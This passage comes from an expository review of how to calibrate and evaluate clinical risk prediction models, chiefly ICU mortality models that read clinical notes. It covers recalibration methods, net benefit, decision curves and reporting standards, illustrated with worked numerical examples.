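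Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, found the same problem with six algorithms. One of their tests used MIMIC-III, where 17% of patients died within 90 days of ICU admission. Every model that used a correction overestimated risk. In their simulations, re-estimating the intercept removed the average error but did not change the slopes, so some models stayed miscalibrated.

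Balancing sometimes improves ranking. In the simulations by Carriero and colleagues, it slightly improved the discrimination of support vector machines and random forests, mainly when only 2% of patients had the event. In the largest dataset that Andersen and colleagues used, undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC for low blood sugar from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. A researcher who cares only about ranking could justify undersampling, provided that someone corrects the probabilities afterwards.

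The event-graph model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* was trained on batches with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors. It ranked later patients from the same hospital well, with an AUROC of about 0.90, but its predicted risks were poorly calibrated, with a raw ECE between 0.17 and 0.19.

A loss function can distort risks even when every patient appears exactly once. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, used focal loss on a model that reads vital signs, laboratory values and radiology reports. The outcome was broader than death, since it also included starting mechanical ventilation or drugs that raise blood pressure within 24 hours. Only 2.8% of the hourly samples were positive. For a predicted risk q, the loss was

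−0.75 × (1 − q)² × log q if the patient deteriorated, and −0.25 × q² × log(1 − q) if not.

The weights 0.75 and 0.25 make each positive case count three times as much as each negative one. The squared terms shrink the loss on cases that the model already gets nearly right, so lowering a predicted risk from 20% to 3% reduces the loss only slightly. For a patient whose true risk is 2.8%, the predicted risk q that minimizes the average loss is about 29%. A model that minimized this loss perfectly would therefore overstate the typical patient's risk tenfold.

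The results fit that calculation. AUROC was 0.786, ECE was 0.213, and the Brier score was 0.076, which is worse than the 0.027 obtained by predicting a 2.8% risk for every patient. Sadanandan then divided all the log-odds by 0.26. This lowered the ECE to 0.024, but AUROC did not change because the division kept patients in the same order. The divisor was fitted to the test data, so the corrected ECE is somewhat optimistic, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large drop.

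### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training patients. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients die, and a word unrelated to death occurs in only two patients' training notes. There is a 1% chance that both patients died, so among 1,000 such words, about ten will look like perfect predictors of death. Plain logistic regression can keep improving its fit by raising these words' coefficients without limit, so a new patient whose note contains one of them gets a predicted risk close to 100%.

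Chance patterns like these push predictions towards 0% and 100%. Suppose model A overfits so that every patient's log-odds are twice as far from the average patient's as they should be. Its risks of 2%, 13% and 60% become 0.4%, 17% and 95%. In the lowest band, it predicts about 3 deaths, and 14 occur. In the highest, it predicts 95, and 60 occur. The calibration slope is 0.5, but the AUROC is still 0.863.

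In practice overfitting also reorders some patients, so AUROC usually drops. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, calibration slopes were worst when events were rare, the training set was small and there were many predictors. Undersampling makes overfitting worse because it throws data away. In the most extreme scenario, it left only about 25 patients who had the event and 25 who did not to fit a model with 24 predictors. Ordinary logistic regression then often had no solution, because some combination of predictors separated the two groups perfectly. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients still worked.

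### Overconfidence in neural networks

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the much larger networks of its day were poorly calibrated, giving their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justified.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" traces poor calibration to the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident about them. This extra confidence is unwarranted on new examples. In a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, the loss on test images got worse late in training while the error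 rate improved from 29% to 27%.

Calibration was also worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalization (which rescales signals between layers), or had only a weak penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features cause poor calibration.

Later work suggests that large networks are not always overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested recent image models and found them underconfident on familiar kinds of images. The most accurate models were not the best calibrated. One recent network was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older one was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Calibration also seems to depend heavily on how a network is trained. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the networks with the best raw calibration had been trained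 with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.

All of this evidence comes from images and may not transfer to clinical notes. It did not transfer well even between kinds of image: on four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found older and newer convolutional networks better calibrated than transformers, a pattern that had not appeared with ordinary web photographs. Architecture alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model that reads notes will be overconfident or underconfident.

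### Why models that read notes are exposed

Notes supply a very large number of inputs, and few patients die. The bag-of-words model of Mahbub and colleagues had about ten terms for every patient who died within two days, even before the team set any patients aside for testing. The transformer that Bakumenko and colleagues fine-tuned has far more adjustable weights than the roughly 1,200 deaths it learned from. Earlier training on unlabelled text helps because the network does not have to learn language from those deaths, but it does not protect against a wrong base rate.

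Researchers are also tempted to balance the training data when the death rate is low, particularly if they report results at a 50% cut-off. A language model that answers from a prompt alone has not learned the hospital's death rate, so it can over-predict death.

Cutting notes to fit a model's length limit mainly weakens discrimination, but it can also harm calibration. Bakumenko and colleagues joined all the notes from the first 48 hours and cut off whatever exceeded their model's limit. Sadanandan used only the latest radiology report, cut at 512 tokens, and about a third of the stays had no report. A model trained and used on notes cut in the same way can still be calibrated, because it learns how often patients die given the part it reads. Its predicted risks are closer to the base rate. Calibration can fail when the cut removes different content in use than in training, for instance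 at a hospital that writes longer notes or puts the assessment at the end, because the model then applies what it learned from one part of the record to another.

Researchers choose a final model in a way that misses all these errors. They train many candidate versions and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. The event-graph model and Sadanandan's model were selected by validation AUROC, and Bakumenko and colleagues selected theirs by AUPRC. Neither measure changes when a strictly increasing function is applied to the predicted risks, so a version like model B is as likely to be selected as one like model A, and it will be selected if its score is 0.001 higher.

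Choosing the version of a model with the lowest error can even favor worse probabilities. In the image network that Guo and colleagues followed, error reached its lowest point after the loss had begun to worsen, so the version with the lowest error was overconfident. Choosing by the loss itself, as Carriero and colleagues did when tuning their models, avoids this problem because the loss penalizes wrong probabilities as well as wrong rankings. It would not have corrected a model trained on balanced classes unless the validation patients had the real death rate.

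### Calibrated risks that barely separate patients

A model can also be well calibrated but rank patients poorly. Suppose model D splits the same 1,000 patients in half, perhaps by a weak predictor such as the day of admission. It gives 500 patients a risk of 9%, and 45 of them die. It gives the other 500 a risk of 11%, and 55 die. Its predictions match the death rate in each group exactly, so its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.528, barely above chance.

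Model D barely distinguishes between patients, but its Brier score of 0.0899 is better than the 0.119 of model B, which ranks them well. Model D's score is almost the same as the 0.090 from predicting a 10% risk of death for every patient.

A real model can also rank patients better than another model does and still be worse calibrated. One of the models that Andersen and colleagues retrained estimates the chance of coronary artery disease in people with chest pain. It had an AUROC of 0.76, with an intercept of 0.05 and a slope of 1.02, both close to ideal. The undersampled ICU model ranked its patients considerably better, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its intercept was −3.16.

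Replacing model B's three numbers with 2%, 13% and 60% turns it into model A, but no change to model D's two numbers would do this because the 100 patients at highest risk are spread across both of its groups.

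## The case for ranking first and correcting the probabilities afterwards

People who put ranking first want a team to concentrate on separating patients who will die from patients who will survive, because recalibration cannot provide that separation. They would then have the team correct the predicted probabilities using a modest set of local outcomes.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, gave the argument an exact form. Take a loss that rewards correct probabilities, such as the Brier score, and let g be any function that replaces a model's outputs with other numbers. Then

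refinement error = the lowest average loss that any g can reach,

calibration error = the model's average loss − refinement error.

The loss is the sum of calibration error, which a perfect correction would remove, and refinement error, which no correction can reduce. Correcting model B's inflated risks lowers its Brier score from 0.119 to 0.060, so about half of its loss was calibration error. Model D barely separates patients who die from those who survive, and its score of 0.090 is all refinement error, so model B has the lower score after correction.

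Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, proved that calibration is enough to turn a perfect ranker's scores into true probabilities. If a model has the highest possible AUROC, its scores rise strictly with patients' true risk. Patients with the same score then have the same true risk, so replacing the score with their death rate gives each of them the right probability. With real models, patients who share a score usually differ in true risk, so the corrected probability is only their average risk.

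Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reach their minimum at different points in training, so stopping when the validation loss is lowest is a compromise that minimizes neither. They recommend fitting a quick correction to the probabilities after each pass through the training data and keeping the version with the lowest loss after correction. This lowered the test loss on image data and on most of the larger tabular datasets they tried. Results on small datasets were noisier, which matters for ICU cohorts with a few hundred deaths. On the view that ranking should come first, choosing a model by AUROC is a reasonable shortcut.

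### Uses that need only the order

Suppose a team can review 20 of the 1,000 patients today. With model A, the team would pick 20 from the highest band, about 12 of whom would die. Model B's inflated risks would not change that list. With model D, the team would pick 20 from the 11% group, about two of whom would die.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* reports results for flagging the tenth of stays that its event-graph model ranked as highest risk. In the Boston test sets, the flagged stays included 44% to 50% of deaths, and 62% to 67% of the flagged patients died. In the eICU hospitals, the flagged stays included 40% of deaths, and 48% of the flagged patients died.

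Sadanandan likewise proposes the 2026 deterioration model mainly as a continuous score for directing attention. The model was less convincing as an alarm, catching 26.6% of deteriorations and raising about three false alerts for every true one at the threshold with the best F1 score.

A ranked list suits a team whose capacity is fixed in advance. It does not help the team decide whether 20 reviews is the right number, because the twentieth patient might have a 60% risk of death on one day and 5% on another. A hospital also cannot merge the lists of two units if their models use different scales.

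### Four ways to correct the probabilities

All four common methods use predictions and outcomes for patients the model was not trained on, and they do not change the model. In the table, L is the log-odds of the original prediction.

| Method | Corrected prediction | Parameters | Data needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | Log-odds of a + L | 1 | Least, often a few hundred patients | Unchanged |
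| Logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) | Log-odds of a + b × L | 2 | Somewhat more | Unchanged if b is above 0 |
| Temperature scaling | Log-odds of L / T | 1 | About as little as an intercept update | Unchanged |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function of the prediction | One per step | Most | Can change slightly, because steps create ties |

An intercept update adds the same number, the calibration intercept, to every patient's log-odds. For model B, a shift of −1.9 changes predicted risks of 20%, 50% and 90% to about 3.6%, 13% and 57%, close to the true risks of 2%, 13% and 60%. This reduces the ECE from 0.23 to 0.014.

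In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) describe a model for indolent prostate cancer (cancer unlikely to cause harm) developed on 409 clinic patients, 20% of whom had it. Among 278 men from a screening program, 49% had it, and the model's predictions were far too low. The calibration intercept was 2.58, but the slope was 1.01. Shifting the intercept removed the average error and left the AUROC at 0.75. Re-estimating all seven coefficients on the same 278 men caused overfitting, with an expected slope of 0.86 in new patients.

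The precision of an intercept depends mostly on the number of deaths. With 1,000 patients like those in the example, 100 of whom die, its standard error is about 0.13, so the plausible range around a corrected risk of 10% is 8% to 12.5%. With 300 patients and 30 deaths, the range is about 6.5% to 15%.

**Logistic recalibration** also corrects risks that are too extreme or too cautious. For model B, the fitted values are a = −2.10 and b = 1.17, which change the risks to 2.4%, 11% and 62%.

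A second example from Vergouwe and colleagues shows why the slope can matter more than the base rate. A model of death after brain injury was developed on patients of whom 24% died and tested on a group of whom 34% died. The intercept was still almost exactly right, at −0.01, because the new patients' data explained the higher death rate. The slope was 1.25, so the predictions were not extreme enough. Statistical tests detected this only with at least about 660 patients, or roughly 225 deaths at that death rate. An ICU where 10% of patients die would need more than 2,000 patients to record as many deaths.

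Vergouwe and colleagues choose between methods by comparing a fully re-estimated model with the original, then with an intercept update, then with logistic recalibration. They stop at the first comparison in which the re-estimated model does not fit significantly better, and keep the simpler version.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks, is a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling. It divides the log-odds of each prediction by a temperature T. A T above 1 moves risks towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of 0, so it doesn't change.

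Temperature scaling leaves a 50% prediction unchanged, which is a serious limitation for model B, whose 50% band has a death rate of 13%. The best-fitting temperature, about 0.64, gives risks of 10%, 50% and 97%, which moves the highest band in the wrong direction. Berta and colleagues note that imbalanced data require an added intercept, which turns the method into logistic recalibration. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) reports inconsistent results from temperature scaling, which it describes as lacking an intercept.

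Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts patients by score and starts with each patient's outcome, 0 or 1, as their estimated risk. Whenever a group has a higher death rate than the next higher-scoring group, the method merges the two and assigns both the combined rate. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the score rises.

In the ten-patient example used to explain AUROC, the patients at 40% and 80% died. Isotonic regression gives the seven lowest patients a risk of 0% and the patient at 80% a risk of 100%. The patient at 40% died and the one at 60% survived, so both get 50%. This turns a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which raises the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.97. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) proved in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that the method never lowers the AUROC on the data it is fitted to,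 and that the calibration error on that data is always zero.

A new patient scored above 80% would now get a 100% risk of death based on a single earlier patient, a failure that Menon and colleagues describe. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, isotonic regression was fitted on about 360 patients, and all three models still failed the calibration test in four of five data splits. Platt scaling improved all three. In the kidney study, calibration slopes were 0.51 to 0.83 after isotonic regression and 0.79 to 1.00 after Platt scaling.

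Here is model B after each correction. The AUROC is 0.863 in every row.

| Correction | 700 patients (2% die) | 200 patients (13% die) | 100 patients (60% die) | Predicted deaths (actual: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 90% | 330 |
| Intercept shift of −1.9 | 3.6% | 13% | 57% | 109 |
| Logistic recalibration | 2.4% | 11% | 62% | 100 |
| Temperature scaling | 10% | 50% | 97% | 269 |
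| Isotonic regression | 2% | 13% | 60% | 100 |

Isotonic regression looks perfect here because model B has only three distinct scores and there are many patients at each.

### Recalibrated ICU models

Temperature scaling left the AUROC of Sadanandan's deterioration model at 0.786 and cut its ECE from 0.213 to 0.024. It worked without an intercept because the training loss had raised the typical patient's predicted risk to about 29%, which is still below 50%. A temperature below 1 moves predictions away from 50%, so a temperature of 0.26 lowered that risk to about 3%.

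At a base rate of 2.8%, however, an ECE of 0.024 means very little. Predicting zero risk for everyone would give an ECE of 0.028, and predicting 2.8% for everyone would give 0. The corrected Brier score of 0.030 is still worse than the 0.027 from predicting 2.8% for everyone. Since the model does separate patients, some correction must be able to beat that constant prediction, but temperature scaling did not.

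Much of the remaining error probably concerns the patients who matter most, those who trigger an alarm. The alarm threshold, set at 47% before correction, flagged about 3% of samples, and 25.1% of those deteriorated. After temperature scaling, each of these samples has a predicted risk of at least 39%. The corrected predictions therefore overstate their risk by at least 13 percentage points on average, but this adds only about 0.004 to the ECE.

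The notes model of Bakumenko and colleagues is the better test because it predicts only death and uses only notes. Isotonic regression lowered its Brier score from 0.105 to 0.072, which is clearly better than a constant prediction, and brought the calibration intercept to −0.12 and the slope to 1.00. The reported ECE fell only from 0.209 to 0.143, which is hard to reconcile with the near-ideal slope and intercept, so the Brier score is probably the more reliable measure.

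The choice of isotonic regression is questionable. Bakumenko and colleagues compared it with Platt and temperature scaling and picked the method with the lowest ECE on the validation stays. They appear to have fitted the corrections on those same stays, where isotonic regression has almost no calibration error by construction. It also lowered the model's AUPRC by creating ties. Since the original slope was already 0.92, an intercept shift would probably have corrected most of the calibration error without changing the ranking.

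Their combined model needed no separate recalibration. It is a logistic regression on the log-odds from the notes model and the vital-signs model, fitted on about 2,400 validation stays with the real death rate, so it is in effect logistic recalibration with two inputs. On the test stays, its calibration slope was 0.98 and its intercept was −0.16.

There is otherwise little evidence from models that read notes, but results from models without notes support the same approach. Platt scaling on 3,037 stays cut the event-graph model's ECE from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015 in patients from the same hospital. *Calibrated and Interpretable Machine Learning for ICU Mortality Prediction* used 53,866 admissions from MIMIC-IV and set aside 8% of them, about 4,300, only for calibration. The Brier score fell from 0.134 to 0.078 for one tree-based model and from 0.151 to 0.076 for another. Predicting the base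 rate for everyone would have scored about 0.096, so both models did worse than that baseline before calibration and better after it.

### Objections

All of these corrections need outcomes from the place and period in which staff will use the model. Supporters of ranking first can fairly answer that these outcomes are easy to get, because hospitals already record who died. A unit with 1,000 admissions and 100 deaths a year could estimate an intercept within a year, while the model runs in the background and nobody acts on its predictions. This argument is weaker for a small unit, where 30 deaths leave a wide margin of error.

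A more serious objection is that recalibration corrects average risks but can leave the risks for subgroups wrong. Suppose the 200 patients whom model A puts at 13% include 100 surgical patients, of whom 5 die, and 100 medical patients, of whom 21 die. Any recalibration based only on the score gives both groups the same risk. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, intercept and slope adjustments often improve calibration strongly but ensure only weak calibration.

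One response is to recalibrate each group separately. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does this by fitting a separate intercept and slope for each diagnosis group of ICU patients. This works only for predefined groups with enough deaths in each. It can also change the ranking, because two patients with equal scores but different diagnoses can get different risks, so the overall AUROC can rise or fall.

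Sometimes the inputs mean something different in the new setting. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, warns that simple updates work poorly in this case and that researchers may have to re-estimate individual effects. This is hard for models that read notes. In the prostate example, 278 men were too few to re-estimate seven coefficients, and a bag-of-words model can have 5,000. A hospital whose staff use words differently may therefore have no practical way to correct the model beyond adjusting its intercept and slope.

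The last objection is that the correction has to be repeated indefinitely. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested update intervals from one quarter to two years on survival after lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. More frequent updating worked better, and recalibration was less sensitive to the interval than the other strategies. This favors the simple methods, since a two-parameter fit takes almost no computing. The hospital still has to collect the outcomes and make someone responsible for checking them. How often they need checking depends on how quickly its patients and notes change.

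## The case for requiring correct probabilities before use

People who hold this view accept that recalibration works, but they want it done and checked on local patients before staff act on any of the model's predicted risks. Their central argument is that when a predicted risk triggers an action, errors in the risk can select the wrong patients. Suppose a hospital wants a senior doctor to review every patient whose risk of death is 15% or more. If the model's risks are too high, the doctor will review patients the hospital never meant to include. A high AUROC does not prevent this, because AUROC does not depend on which patients fall above 15%.

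Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk, tested on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk, while QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. At the usual risk threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and QRISK2 would select 110. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore nearly double the number of men selected for intervention.

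### Where a threshold comes from

Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who would otherwise die, and H the harm of acting on a patient who would have survived anyway, in the same units. For a patient whose true risk is r, the expected gain from acting is

r × B − (1 − r) × H.

The gain is positive when the odds r / (1 − r) exceed H / B. The decision threshold is the risk at which benefit and harm balance:

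threshold = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B / H).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit this formula to Pauker and Kassirer. A threshold of 15% means that the benefit of one timely review equals the harm of about 5.7 needless ones. Doctors may find it easier to say how many patients they would review to reach one who would otherwise die, which at 15% is six or seven. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give the example of a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, a threshold of 10%. The urologist would not biopsy a patient whose risk is below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection.

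A treatment can also harm patients who would have died without it. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a second formula for cases where doctors are trying to prevent the predicted event, as with death in the ICU. The threshold is then the treatment's risk of harm divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug prevents one death in ten but kills 1.5% of the patients who receive it, the threshold is 0.015 / 0.10, or 15%.

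In the 1,000-patient example, model A predicts the true risks of 2%, 13% and 60% for the three bands, and model B predicts 20%, 50% and 90%. Model A predicts a risk above 15% for 100 patients, and treating them would prevent 6 deaths and cause 1.5. Model B predicts a risk above 15% for all 1,000, and treating them would prevent 10 deaths and cause 15.

A miscalibrated model changes the effective alert threshold without staff knowing. The raw risks from the notes model of Bakumenko and colleagues overstated the odds of death more than fourfold, so an alert set at 15% would have gone off at a true risk of about 4%. Staff would have been acting as if one timely review were worth about 25 needless ones.

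### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a way of scoring models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, needs only the test data and a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

True positives are flagged patients who die, false positives are flagged patients who survive, and N is the number of patients. The odds t / (1 − t) equal H / B, so the formula counts each needless action at its cost relative to a timely one. At a threshold of 15%:

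- Model A flags 100 patients, of whom 60 die: 60/1,000 − 40/1,000 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.053.
- Model B flags all 1,000, of whom 100 die: 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 0.15/0.85 = −0.059.

Model A is as useful as a test that finds 53 of the patients who will die and raises no false alarms. Model B has the same AUROC but a negative net benefit. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, so a hospital would do better to ignore model B than to follow it.

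Net benefit is positive only if the share of flagged patients who die is above the threshold. Sadanandan's deterioration model has negative net benefit at its 39% alarm threshold, even after temperature scaling, because only about a quarter of the samples above that threshold deteriorated. A hospital that had chosen that threshold would have done better to switch the alarm off.

The formula also shows why wrong risks can never do better than true ones. Flagging a patient with true risk r adds (r − t) / (1 − t) to the total on average, which is positive when r is above the threshold t and negative when it is below. The best policy is therefore to flag only the patients whose true risk is above the threshold, and an error in predicted risk lowers the total only when it puts a patient on the wrong side. At a threshold of 15%, Model B loses nothing by predicting 90% for patients whose true risk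 is 60%, since both are above the threshold. Most of its loss comes from predicting 20% for patients whose true risk is 2%, because it flags patients who should not be flagged.

Hospitals and patients differ in how they weigh benefit against harm, so analysts repeat the calculation over a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. The table gives these results for the same 1,000 patients. It includes model D, the calibrated model that gives half the patients a risk of 9% and the other half 11%.

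| Threshold | Flag everyone | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 15% | −0.059 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.286 | 0.043 | −0.006 | 0 |
| 55% | −1.000 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 70% | −2.000 | 0 | −0.033 | 0 |

Model D is nearly useless, but it never does worse than flagging everyone or nobody, whereas Model B does worse than flagging nobody at three of the six thresholds.

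Model B could do as well as model A with a different cut-off. If its alert went off at a predicted risk of 60%, it would flag the same 100 patients and have the same net benefit of 0.053. But staff could find that cut-off only by counting deaths at each level of predicted risk. They would then have done the work of recalibration, and the screen would still show wrong probabilities.

Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied the pattern more generally. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of AUROC and event rate, then distorted the correct risks by changing the calibration intercept or slope, which left the AUROC alone. Every distortion lowered net benefit. Some made a model harmful, meaning worse than treating everyone or treating nobody:

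| Error in the risks | Where the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Too high | Thresholds above the event rate |
| Too low | Thresholds below the event rate |
| Too extreme | Both |
| Too close to the average | Nowhere |

Model B falls in the first row because its predicted risks are too high and the 15% threshold is above the 10% death rate. However, miscalibration did less damage in the simulations when discrimination was better and when the threshold was close to the event rate. A model that ranks patients very well therefore has some protection, though not enough in model B's case.

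Van Calster and Vickers found the same harm in real patients. They built a model on 150 Norwegian men treated for testicular cancer, to predict whether the remaining lymph nodes held only benign tissue, and tested it on 315 men in Indiana. The AUROC was 0.77, but the calibration slope was 0.53, so the predicted risks were much too extreme. The model was worse than treating every man as positive at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than treating none as positive between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, but they fitted it to the same 315 men, so the result is optimistic.

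### Comparing hospitals

Health systems also use predicted risks to judge ICUs. They calculate each unit's observed-to-expected mortality ratio and treat a value above 1 as a sign of worse care than in the reference hospitals and a value below 1 as a sign of better care. This calculation uses neither a risk threshold nor the ranking of patients within the unit.

If the 1,000 patients are one unit's admissions and the unit provides average care, its ratio of observed to expected deaths is 100/100 = 1 with model A as the reference. With model B it is 100/330 = 0.30, so an average unit looks excellent. A unit with the same patients and twice as many deaths would score 0.61 and still look much better than average.

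Model B makes every unit look better than it is, but comparing units only with each other does not correct for this, because the size of the error depends on which patients a unit admits. For example, suppose two more units each treat 1,000 patients and provide average care.

| Unit | Patients in the 2%, 13% and 60% bands | Deaths | Ratio with model A | Ratio with model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 850, 100, 50 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
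| Sicker patients | 500, 300, 200 | 169 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

With model B, the second unit appears to do much worse than the first, although they differ only in how ill their patients were on arrival. A regulator using these ratios would penalize hospitals for accepting the sickest patients.

Models that read notes probably carry an extra risk in this use. If staff in one unit describe similar patients in gloomier terms than staff elsewhere, the model will predict more deaths there and the unit's ratio of observed to expected deaths will fall. A model could be well calibrated across all hospitals combined and still have this problem, so a regulator would have to check calibration at each hospital.

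### Talking to a family

An alert that fires at a predicted risk of 15% needs accurate probabilities only around 15%. When clinicians tell a family the predicted risk, it could be anything from 1% to 99%, so the model has to be well calibrated across that whole range.

A doctor using model B would tell the families of 200 patients that the risk of death is 50%, but 174 of those patients would leave hospital alive. The doctor would tell another 100 families that the risk is 90%, but 40 of those patients would survive. Some families might agree to stop life support after hearing such a figure. The resulting deaths would enter the hospital's data as correct predictions, making the error harder to find.

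Overly optimistic predictions also cause harm. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. They call such a model clinically unacceptable if it strongly overestimates the chance, however well it discriminates, because it gives couples false hope. The same seems true of a model that predicts a 10% risk of death for a dying patient whose family is given the estimate.

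Probabilities given to families are also the hardest to test, because families are most likely to ask about high-risk patients, who are few in a typical test set. Even with good data, a doctor can honestly say only that, for example, about 60 of every 100 patients with a given score die in hospital. This figure describes a group, and the doctor may know things about the individual patient that are not in the notes.

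### What the standards require

Two international standards cover this ground. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they publish a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, developed it through two survey rounds and a consensus meeting, and it replaces a version from 2015. Several items bear on calibration. Authors should:

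- name every measure and plot they used to evaluate the model, with calibration, discrimination and clinical utility as the examples, and give results with confidence intervals;
- describe any recalibration after the evaluation;
- say why and how they balanced the classes, if they did, and whether they recalibrated afterwards;
- explain how they chose any threshold.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for people who read such papers or decide whether to buy or use a model. It has 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how the team tested it. They include whether the team recalibrated after correcting for class imbalance and whether it evaluated performance appropriately, for example by calibration, discrimination and net benefit. A "no" raises a concern about the study but is not automatically a reason to reject it.

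Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI requires correct probabilities before use, so a hospital that wants them has to set that requirement itself. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. A team that measured only AUROC could apparently comply by saying so and giving a reason. PROBAST+AI rates the quality of the testing separately from the quality of the model, and a thorough test of a badly calibrated model can receive a good rating.

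Many published models do not even meet the standards. According to Moons and colleagues, reviews over two decades have found that most published models are poor and that their reported performance is at high risk of bias. Van Calster and colleagues wrote in 2019 that reviews had found calibration was assessed far less often than discrimination. This does not seem to have changed much. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for cardiac surgery, reports that machine-learning studies leave out calibration more often than any other measure, even when they claim external validation. Exact compliance rates are harder to find, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a scoring tool meant to make them comparable across fields.

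The event-graph model satisfies the PROBAST+AI question on class imbalance because its team recalibrated it after balanced training. Sadanandan's corrected results do not satisfy the question on data leakage, because the correction used the test data.

### Objections

The most practical objection, which has good support, is that clinicians seldom use explicit thresholds, so the arithmetic above rarely describes how they decide. Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that doctors have not widely used the threshold model, because its thresholds look implausibly different from those seen in practice. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that doctors misjudge individual patients' risks and that the thresholds they state do not match the ones they act on.

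Defenders reply that doctors have implicit thresholds. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey in which 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, decided whether to treat hypothetical patients with a possible lung clot or a possible relapse of leukemia. Fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, as the threshold model predicts. A version of the model that mixed calculation with intuition fitted their choices best. The evidence is fairly weak because the researchers told participants the benefits and harms and, in some cases, the threshold itself, information that doctors on a busy unit don't get.

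Vickers and colleagues argue that a probability has no clinical use if doctors cannot compare it with a threshold. That goes a little too far, since a team can use the scores to review the 20 patients at highest risk without setting a threshold. A better reply to the objection that doctors don't think in thresholds is that alert software requires one. Someone has to enter the threshold before any alert can go off, and it matches the risk they intended only if the predicted probabilities are correct. The objection therefore has some force against using a displayed risk at the bedside, but very little against calibrating the probabilities used for alerts.

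A second objection is that no model can be correct for every kind of patient, so requiring correct probabilities would rule out every model. Defenders reply that they ask only for moderate calibration, not strong calibration, which would require the model to be correct for every kind of patient. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) concluded in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* that moderate calibration guarantees decisions no worse than treating everyone or treating nobody.

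If a moderately calibrated model gives a group of patients a risk at or above the threshold, their true death rate is also at or above it, so by the earlier formula, flagging them cannot lower net benefit. Patients the model leaves unflagged have a death rate below the threshold, so flagging them would lower net benefit.

However, the guarantee applies to the average, which can hide a loss for particular groups. Suppose the 200 patients to whom model A gives a 13% risk are again half surgical and half medical, and that 5 of the surgical patients and 21 of the medical patients die. At a threshold of 15%, model A flags none of them. Flagging the 100 medical patients would raise net benefit from 0.053 to 0.060 and bring a doctor to 21 more patients who are going to die. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately in any group that is large enough to test and that staff would want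 to treat differently.

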